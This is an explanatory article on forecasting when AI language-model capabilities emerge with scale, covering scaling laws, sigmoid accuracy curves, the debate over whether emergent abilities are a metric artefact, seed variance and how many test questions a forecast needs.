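# Forecasting when an AI capability will emerge and how fast it will then grow

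## What an emergence threshold is and what a forecast of one must state

A capability forecast estimates how well future AI systems will do a task. Most forecasts concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers have made language models stronger largely by training bigger ones on more text. The usual measure of this scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

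On many benchmarks, small models and models ten times larger both do no better than guessing, but scores rise steeply at some still larger size. A forecaster who extends the flat stretch will miss this rise, but expecting one because it happened on other benchmarks can also be wrong, since some scores stay flat.

### Smooth loss, uneven accuracy

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a power law as compute, model size or the amount of text grows, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)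 gives the law in its general form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $L_{\infty}$ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. $A$ sets the size of the excess loss above the floor, and $\alpha$ sets how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by $10^{-\alpha}$. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss therefore follows a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, which is easy to extrapolate.

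The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with no floor and put the exponent for compute at about 0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. Later work adds the floor and separates the number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from the number of training tokens $D$. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the data behind Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022, and got, in rounded figures,

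$$L(N,D) \approx 1.817 + 482\,N^{-0.348} + 2085\,D^{-0.366}$$

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, this gives a loss of 1.97. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, or about a hundred times the compute, the predicted loss falls to 1.89.

Within one training recipe, the law can predict loss very well. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a fit to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. But the slope differs between training regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model. Why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent are still research questions, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines.

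Accuracy on a particular task need not improve as smoothly as overall test loss. A fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.89 is averaged over every token in the test text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of any such text. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe the standard example, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Overall test loss falls smoothly over the same range of model sizes.

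Scoring adds another difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces how a multiple-choice score is calculated. The log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer is exponentiated to get a probability, then divided by the total probability of all the listed options to get a share. The model scores 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

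Suppose a small model gives the correct option 2% and the best wrong option 3%. A larger one gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled and the score is still 0. A third model gives them 6% and 5%, and the score is 1. So accuracy depends on how the wrong options move as well, and a trend in loss carries little information about that. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer. After the division by the listed options only 40% did, and the final step to accuracy weakened the link further. (Whether sudden rises are therefore just an effect of the scoring rule is in dispute.)

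### The accuracy curve

Plot a benchmark score against the logarithm of training compute and the result is an accuracy curve. On the left it runs flat at chance level, the score a model gets by guessing: 25% on four-option questions, about 0% where the model must write its own answer. Then it rises, and on the right it levels off at a ceiling. Forecasters usually describe this shape with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

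$$S(x) = f + \frac{c - f}{1 + e^{-k(x - m)}}, \qquad x = \log_{10} C$$

The floor $f$ is chance level and $c$ is the ceiling. The midpoint $m$ is the log-compute at which the score is halfway between them, and changing it shifts the whole curve left or right. The steepness $k$ sets how narrow the rise is.

Take an invented benchmark with $f = 25$, $c = 95$, $m = 24$ and $k = 3$:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
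|---|---|
| 10²² | 25.2% |
| 10²³ | 28.3% |
| 10²⁴ | 60.0% |
| 10²⁵ | 91.7% |
| 10²⁶ | 94.8% |

Almost all of the rise occurs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. With only the first two rows, someone could hardly tell the curve from a flat line.

How steep a curve is depends partly on the benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a sigmoid to the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, and relates the slope to how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models start passing them at about the same level of capability, so the curve is steep.

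The ceiling may not be 100%, and it deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted sigmoids to performance during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for correct answers. Different training methods levelled off at different heights. For example, raising the numerical precision of the model's last layer moved the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. These curves each follow a single model through training, whereas a benchmark curve usually compares many models, but there is no obvious reason why a benchmark curve's ceiling should be any more fixed.

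### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the field its usual definition, that an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On its own, this definition would include skills that improve gradually. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the paper's claims depend on both. The paper describes both elsewhere, saying that performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above it, and that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the small models.

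One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 2×10²² FLOP, the amount used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models jumped at 10²³ FLOP. Both families are long obsolete, but the example is still useful because the same test gave two thresholds a factor of five apart.

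The training compute, in FLOP, at which an ability emerges depends on how the model is trained. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, while Google's PaLM with 62 billion performed above chance despite being trained with less compute. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

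Wei and colleagues also describe something close to a failed negative forecast. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM then scored above chance at 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP without the architectural changes those developers had suggested. However, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models stayed at chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may never emerge.

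### Three things called a threshold

Here, *emergence threshold* means the scale at which a score first rises clearly above chance. That scale depends on what margin counts as "clearly" and on how many questions the test has. On a four-option test, the standard error of a guessing model's score is about 3 points with 200 questions and about 1 point with 2,000. If "clearly" means two standard errors, the invented curve above reaches the threshold at about 1.7×10²³ FLOP on the short test and 6.5×10²² on the long one, so the threshold differs by a factor of 2.5 for the same models.

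Other authors take the threshold to be the point where a system reaches a chosen score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) estimated when AI systems would reach a 90% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. Reaching a chosen score is easier to check than a first rise, and it usually happens much later. The invented curve reaches 80% at about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly sixteen times the compute at which the 200-question test first shows a rise.

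AI developers also use the word "threshold" in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. There it means a level of risk, such as a model giving real help to someone planning a biological attack, and no benchmark score is equivalent to that. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring attack plans to see whether the model helped. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a smooth measure that predicts the scale at which such an experiment would come out differently. A forecast that a model will score 80% on a biology benchmark is therefore only an input to a forecast about risk, and using it requires an argument that connects the score to the risk.

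### Three horizontal axes

A developer knows a model's training compute before the run starts, so compute is the natural variable for predicting how a larger model trained by the same recipe will score. It is a weaker predictor across recipes, as the PaLM case shows. It is also often undisclosed. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, and Pimpale and colleagues note that it is no longer public for most frontier models. The usual estimates also count only pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, and leave out reinforcement learning and the computation the model uses while answering.

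Plotting scores against loss removes some of the differences between training recipes. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On some benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), scores stayed near chance until loss fell below a critical value and then improved, often regardless of model size. A forecaster can use a loss threshold to judge whether a model with a known loss is likely to have an ability. To predict which model will reach the threshold, the forecaster must also forecast loss from compute.

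In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, went up and down, or rose suddenly. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data looked better for a task.

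Release date is the only axis that directly gives a calendar date as the answer, and trends in time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete) use it. Pimpale and colleagues concede that a date has no inherent reason to affect performance, and treat it as a stand-in for the combination of growing compute and better algorithms. Release date is therefore suited to forecasting what the best available model will score next year, but is of little use for predicting how any particular model will perform.

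Their own tests support this. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them on later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. In predicting the score of any model, date did worse than compute, with typical errors of 14.6 and 10.2 percentage points respectively. For the best models only, they used date or compute to predict a measure of general capability, then used that measure to predict the score. Date did better in this test, with a typical error of 8.2 points against 10.5 for compute, but the test covers few models and they expect the comparison to be noisy.

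### What a checkable forecast states

A reader must be able to tell two years later, from the text of a forecast alone, whether it came true. The forecast must therefore state the benchmark version, the score, the threshold, the axis, the testing conditions, an interval and a resolution date.

Testing conditions are easy to leave out of a forecast, and they can affect the score more than anything else. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and 87% in the best publicly known scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an existing model, scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The version of the benchmark can matter as much. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used different versions of a test called CommonsenseQA. As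 loss improved, scores rose and fell in the study with fewer answer options but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies also differed in other ways, so the number of options may not be the whole cause.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 stated nearly everything on this list. Before training ended, OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The report plots only one group and gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot redo the forecast.

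Here is a complete forecast for an invented benchmark, dated 7 October 2026.

| Entry | Invented forecast |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | LabPlan 2.1, private test set: 400 four-option questions on planning laboratory experiments |
| Score | Percentage of questions correct, averaged over five runs; chance level 25% |
| Threshold | 80.0%, a chosen score |
| Axis | Release date of the first publicly available model to reach the threshold |
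| Conditions of testing | The maintainers' standard prompt; a Python tool and no web search; at most 100,000 tokens per question; one answer per run |
| Interval | Median 15 September 2027; 80% prediction interval from 1 March 2027 to 30 June 2028 |
| Resolution date | 31 December 2028, from the maintainers' published results; void if they withdraw version 2.1 before then |

An 80% prediction interval should contain the result with a probability of 80%. Here the forecaster assigns a 10% probability to a crossing before March 2027, and another 10% to a crossing after June 2028 or no crossing at all. A model released on 2 February 2027 that scores 81% under the stated conditions would cross the threshold before the interval begins. A score of 83% with web search in May 2027 would not count, because the conditions exclude web search.

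## Choosing a score that shows progress below the threshold

Most benchmarks count only fully correct answers, so a model can improve at a task over several orders of magnitude of training compute while its score stays at zero. To distinguish it from a model that is learning nothing about the task, a forecaster needs a second score that gives credit for partial progress.

### How exact match hides progress

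Exact match gives 1 if the model's whole answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then $p^{10}$.

| Per-token accuracy $p$ | Exact match $p^{10}$ | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Loss per token, $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
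| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

From the first row to the second, errors per answer fall by three and exact match rises by about 11 points. From the second row to the last, errors per answer fall by only one and a half, but exact match rises by 49 points.

The same thing happens when loss follows a power law. If a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 0.8 per token on this task, and every tenfold increase in parameters halves that loss, exact match rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61% over four such increases, which most people would call a jump. The model size at which the jump appears also depends on answer length. With $p$ at 0.9, a model scores 59% on five-token answers and 12% on twenty-token ones.

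Tasks without a token-by-token answer can behave in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which each attempt has an underlying score $Z$ and the benchmark reports only the probability that $Z$ exceeds some bar $\tau$. Suppose $Z$ is normally distributed and the smallest model's average is three standard deviations below the bar. If each step up in scale raises the average by one standard deviation, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 2.3%, 16%, 50% and then 84%. Success rates on coding tasks that require a program to pass every test could plausibly follow such a curve.

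A continuous metric registers partial progress, so a small change in the model's probabilities always produces a small change in the score. Loss per token on the correct answer is one example. Token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, serves the same purpose when averaged over many questions. The expected value of exact match is also a continuous function of $p$, but it rises so unevenly that a test of ordinary size shows no progress at low $p$.

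### The argument that emergence is a mirage

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this formula to argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They tested the formula's predictions on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query at the time, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two 2-digit numbers and added two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

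For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance showed smooth improvement instead. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Some of the flat stretch in earlier plots therefore came from using too few questions to detect a small success rate.

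For other model families, they had to rely on published results. A hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench involved only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade, BIG-Bench's name for ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. They also rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models' scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous metric defined below.

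Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. Small image networks get gradually better at reading handwritten digits as they grow. But if the score counts a success only when a network reads a whole set of digits correctly, the ability seems to appear abruptly.

The arithmetic tests are the best evidence here because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The 92% figure counts the metrics under which people had reported jumps, and two widely used metrics would account for many of those reports anyway, so I would give it less weight without the LaMDA check. Multiple comparisons are also a problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million), and a few of those will look like jumps by chance.

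Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models are not real, which is a narrower claim than their title might suggest. They do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities, but according to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that their paper had debunked the earlier work on emergence.

### Jumps that matter and jumps that remain

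Users usually need the whole task done. A payment is wrong even if nine of its ten digits are right, and CSET points out that a model which can almost perform a task is not much more useful than one which cannot. A forecast about use or risk therefore still has to predict the all-or-nothing score, and the continuous metric is only a way to do that.

In the ten-token example, a forecaster measures $p$ in small models, extrapolates it, and raises the result to the tenth power. That last step magnifies small errors, so someone who forecasts a $p$ of 0.93 when the true value is 0.95 will predict a score of 48% instead of 60%. The 2023 paper applied its smooth metrics only after the jumps they explain had occurred. CSET considers it unresolved whether anyone can find such a metric beforehand and use it to predict a jump, especially for complex tasks.

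Some jumps also remain under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks on which models write their own answers, using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE that give credit for shared words or phrases, and the jumps remained under every metric. However, partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023 showed that BLEU and one version of ROUGE change steeply with a small change in the per-token error rate.

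Wei and colleagues computed loss on the correct answer for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped. On all six, loss improved even at model sizes where the usual score was close to chance, so the small models were learning something. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bends at about the point where the score starts to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, one of which has only 32 questions, accuracy rises at the scale where the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separate. Somebody extrapolating loss from the small models would have known that progress was under way but could still have missed the bend. Wei and colleagues concede that their analysis does not predict the scale of emergence.

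*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a similar conclusion from Du and colleagues, who found that scores still start to rise at a critical loss when the metrics are continuous.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A multiple-choice answer is a letter or a short phrase, so the $p^{10}$ mechanism hardly applies. Instead, the wrong options cause the trouble. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper that tested five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks.

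The log-probability of the correct option correlates closely with compute. Converting it to a probability does not change the order of the models, so the rank correlation with compute stays the same.

Most of the damage occurs at the next step, the division by the total probability of all the listed options:

$$q_{\text{correct}} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The result, $q_{\text{correct}}$, is the probability of the correct choice among the listed options. Papers often report it as a continuous metric. Readers can easily confuse it with $p_{\text{correct}}$, which does not depend on the wrong options.

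From the shares $q_i$ one can calculate either accuracy or the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for forecasts expressed as probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (y_i - q_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model scores 0 if it gives the correct option the whole share, 0.75 if it gives four options equal shares, and 2 if it gives a wrong option the whole share. Switching from shares to the Brier score barely changed the correlations with compute, unlike switching to accuracy. The correlations ranked in the same order, from log-probability (strongest) to accuracy (weakest), in at least 82% of cases across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising them.

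An invented question with four options shows how the link breaks. Three models of increasing size give the correct option 2%, 4% and 8%.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| Probability of each other option | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of the correct option | 50% | 40% | 50% |
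| Brier score | 0.344 | 0.615 | 0.443 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row doubles at each step. Every score listed below the probabilities gets worse and then recovers, because the strongest wrong option gains on the correct one and then falls behind. The two continuous metrics show the steady trend no better than accuracy does.

Accuracy loses even more information. On a four-option question, the model is always right if the correct option's share of the probability is above 50% and always wrong if it is below 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the other options. With a share of 40%, the model is right if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 60%.

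Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these movements do not cancel out over a few hundred questions, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is probable enough to compete with the right answer. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a trend to each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

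This complicates the advice from 2023. The Brier score smoothed LaMDA's average curves, but in 2024 it failed to restore the relation between compute and the score on individual questions. A curve that is smooth across existing models can still be a poor guide to the next one. Averages over many benchmarks may be easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between benchmark scores and bits per character, over 31 language models and twelve benchmarks. Bits per character is a form of loss that can be compared between models that split text into tokens differently. The correlation is strong, but it was measured across finished models rather than forecast in advance, and it is weak evidence about any single test.

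### When runs at the same scale split in two

A model's ability depends on its random seed as well as its size and training data. The seed is a number that sets the model's initial parameters and, often, the order of its training data. Developers usually train one model at each size, so each point on a scaling curve normally comes from a single seed.

In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, but the most common score across all runs jumped from low to high at one size.

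Suppose, hypothetically, that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%, although no single run scores 54%. A researcher who trains only one model at each size sees scores of either 0% or 90%. The chance that the score jumps and then stays high is 15% at the second size, 34% at the third and 23% at the fourth. The chance that the score falls at some point as the models get bigger is 25%. If each size is ten times the previous one, luck alone can move the apparent threshold by a factor of 100.

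Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups were an artefact of exact match. They replaced it with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test sums. The two groups still appeared.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained model. Training large models from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open half-billion-parameter model, randomly reset its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. When they used the 1.5-billion-parameter version with the 10% mixture, the scores no longer formed two groups. Loss on the correct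 answers also formed two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001), while the distribution of ordinary training loss across the same seeds had a single smooth peak.

The failed runs scored 0% on a four-option test, which is worse than guessing, because the models did not answer in the required format. Part of the jump therefore comes from learning to pick a letter, and a forecaster interested in what the models know should separate that from gains in knowledge. A second weakness is that resetting layers is only a stand-in for independent training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) helps with this by using Pythia, a set of open language models, with ten different initialisations at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random points during training,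 when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needs (which earlier words to draw on). These models are tiny by present standards. It is unknown whether frontier models split in the same way, and few developers could afford the training runs needed to test this.

If some runs succeed and others fail at the same scale, the forecast needs both the probability that a run succeeds at that scale and the score of a successful run. At a size where 30% of runs succeed, one developer's next model will probably fail. But if five developers each train such a model independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. The forecast date for the first model to reach a threshold should therefore be earlier than the date for a typical model.

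### Rules for choosing a metric

Forecasters should keep the all-or-nothing score that the forecast is about and add a continuous metric beside it. Which continuous metric to use depends on the form of the answer.

| Form of the answer | Continuous metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One correct text | Loss per token on that text | Requires access to the model's probabilities |
| Multiple choice | Log-probability of the correct option and of each wrong one | Trends for the wrong options may not extrapolate |
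| A long number or code string | Token edit distance | Gives credit for the easy digits |
| A task in several stages | Share of stages completed | Easy early stages can make up most of the score |

Loss on a reference answer works badly when many answers would be right. It is also awkward for models that write out their reasoning first, because the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning. The loss then has to be averaged over many attempts, so it may be simpler to sample until the model succeeds and count the attempts.

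Forecasters should check that a continuous metric predicts the score of interest before relying on it. A model can improve its edit distance on long sums by getting the last digit right, which requires no carrying, and be no closer to being able to add. They can test this on models that already score above zero, by hiding the larger models' scores and seeing whether the smaller models' results on the metric predict them. They should choose the metric before looking at the larger models' results, because with 40 metrics to pick from afterwards, they could find one that shows a smooth curve and another that shows a jump.

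*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends further checks before claiming that an ability is emergent: grouping questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples, and looking inside the model for measures that change before the score does. Forecasters can also train the small models with several seeds, which takes little compute, and plot each run separately instead of the average.

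The last requirement is enough questions. A test of 100 questions cannot record any score between 0% and 1%, and a model with a true success rate of 1% will get all 100 wrong 37% of the time. In general, the chance of no correct answers in $n$ independent questions is $0.99^n$. To bring it below 5%:

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If a model's true success rate is 1%, it takes 299 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which is enough to tell 1% from 0% if a lucky guess is practically impossible. At a true rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Fitting a curve requires a more precise estimate, because with 299 questions the standard error on a score of 1% is about 0.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.25 points takes nearly 1,600 questions.

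Measuring per-token accuracy takes far fewer questions than measuring whole-answer accuracy. For the model in the first table with $p$ at 0.5, you would need about 3,070 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fully correct answer. A hundred questions give a thousand tokens, enough to estimate $p$ with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if errors are independent.

Guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average, so a single correct answer doesn't show that a model has any ability. A score of 26% is two standard errors above chance only if the test has 7,500 questions. Even then, a model whose true score is 26% would reach that threshold only about half the time. Raising its chances to 80%, with a 5% risk of mistaking guessing for ability, takes about 11,700 questions.

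## Fitting accuracy curves to models that already score above chance

Once some models score clearly above chance, a forecaster can fit a curve to their scores and extend it to a larger scale. If every model is still at chance, these fits fail and the forecaster needs other methods. Researchers have tested at least seven ways of fitting and extending the curve. Most have reported average errors of 2 to 6 percentage points, but some of the tests were much harder than others. Part of the difference in difficulty comes from the extrapolation ratio, the target model's compute divided by that of the largest model used in the fit.

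### A sigmoid in log compute

The simplest method fits a sigmoid directly to scores and compute, as Owen did in 2024 with public models from several families. With floor $f$, ceiling $c$, midpoint $m$ and steepness $k$, the sigmoid turns into a straight line in $x = \log_{10} C$:

$$\ln\frac{S - f}{c - S} = k\,(x - m)$$

The number of answer options determines the floor. A forecaster who also knows the ceiling can estimate $k$ and $m$ by fitting a straight line to results from a handful of models.

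Usually nobody knows the ceiling, and it can greatly affect the forecast. Suppose one model scores 32.6% on a four-option test at 2×10²³ FLOP and another scores 45.2% at 5×10²³. Sigmoids with ceilings of 95% and 75% can both pass through these points. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they predict 60% and 57%, a difference too small to detect with a 200-question test. At 10²⁵, they predict 92% and 74%. Estimating the ceiling reliably requires results from models well past the curve's midpoint, and by then most of the rise is over.

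*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* tested a sigmoid of this kind on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved during training). It fitted the curve to checkpoints up to step 80,000 and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 5.5 points, ranging from almost zero on OpenBookQA to 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA. All the checkpoints came from a single training run. Forecasting across several models would normally be harder, because differences in model size or architecture could disturb the trend.

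### From compute to loss, then from loss to accuracy

Loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy, so a two-step fit predicts loss first and then converts it to accuracy. Meta used this method on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tried it on eight benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024).

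Their first step predicts task loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The formula has the same form as the Chinchilla one in parameters $N$ and tokens $D$, with constants fitted to each benchmark:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The second step converts task loss to accuracy with a sigmoid, in which $k$ is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises:

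$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

To fit these constants, they trained a scaling ladder of 16 models, combining four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder used 5.2×10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute of the two target models combined. The targets had 7 and 13 billion parameters and used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. They were trained on about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, so the fit had to extrapolate on that ratio as well as on model size and compute.

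The average error in accuracy was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, both predictions were within 2 points. On ARC-Challenge they were off by about 17% of the true score.

An error in the first step passes into the second, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} \approx \left|\frac{d\,\text{Acc}}{dL}\right|\,\Delta L$$

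The curve is steepest at the midpoint $L_0$, where its slope has magnitude $a|k|/4$. In a hypothetical task with $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$, $k = -10$ and $L_0 = 0.8$, if the target's true loss is 0.8, overestimating it by 5% makes the accuracy forecast about 7 points too low. If the true loss is 0.5, near the top of the curve, the same 5% error makes the forecast only about 1 point too low.

The results for the 13-billion-parameter target vary in a similar way. On CommonsenseQA, the loss predicted in the first step was off by 18.5%, but the final accuracy was off by only 4.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a 9.4% error in loss became a 17.5% error in accuracy. Errors in the two steps can cancel. For the 7-billion-parameter target on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the first step was off by 11.4% and the second, when given the true loss, by 4.3%, yet the final prediction from chaining them was off by only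 1.8%. That looks like luck, so a forecaster should check each step separately before trusting a small final error.

No single kind of loss worked best on every benchmark. Using loss on general web text cut the larger target's error on ARC-Easy from 11.4% to 1.9%, but raised it on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%. The more a small model's task loss varied over its last ten checkpoints, the worse the accuracy forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be (a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks). Anyone with a ladder of small models can therefore identify tasks likely to be forecast poorly before the target model is trained.

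### A direct power law, and curves with a break

The middle step may be unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute with only two constants:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad Q = \frac{S - S_{\text{chance}}}{1 - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $S$ is the score as a fraction, and $Q$ rescales it so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The basic formula assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly, although they offer a variant with a lower ceiling. The basic formula also requires a fixed number of tokens per parameter, which they set at 20.

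This formula also gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against log compute, but the curve is lopsided. It is steepest at $Q = 1/e$, or about 37%, and approaches the ceiling more slowly than a sigmoid does. Suppose $Q$ is 20% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 50% at 10²¹. The power law predicts 74% at 10²² and 88% at 10²³. A sigmoid through the same two points, also with a ceiling of 100%, predicts 80% and 94%, which is 6 points higher in each case.

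The fits used runs from 3×10¹⁸ to 6×10²¹ FLOP and left out any that scored less than 5 points above chance. On larger models, with ratios up to 6.7, the average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

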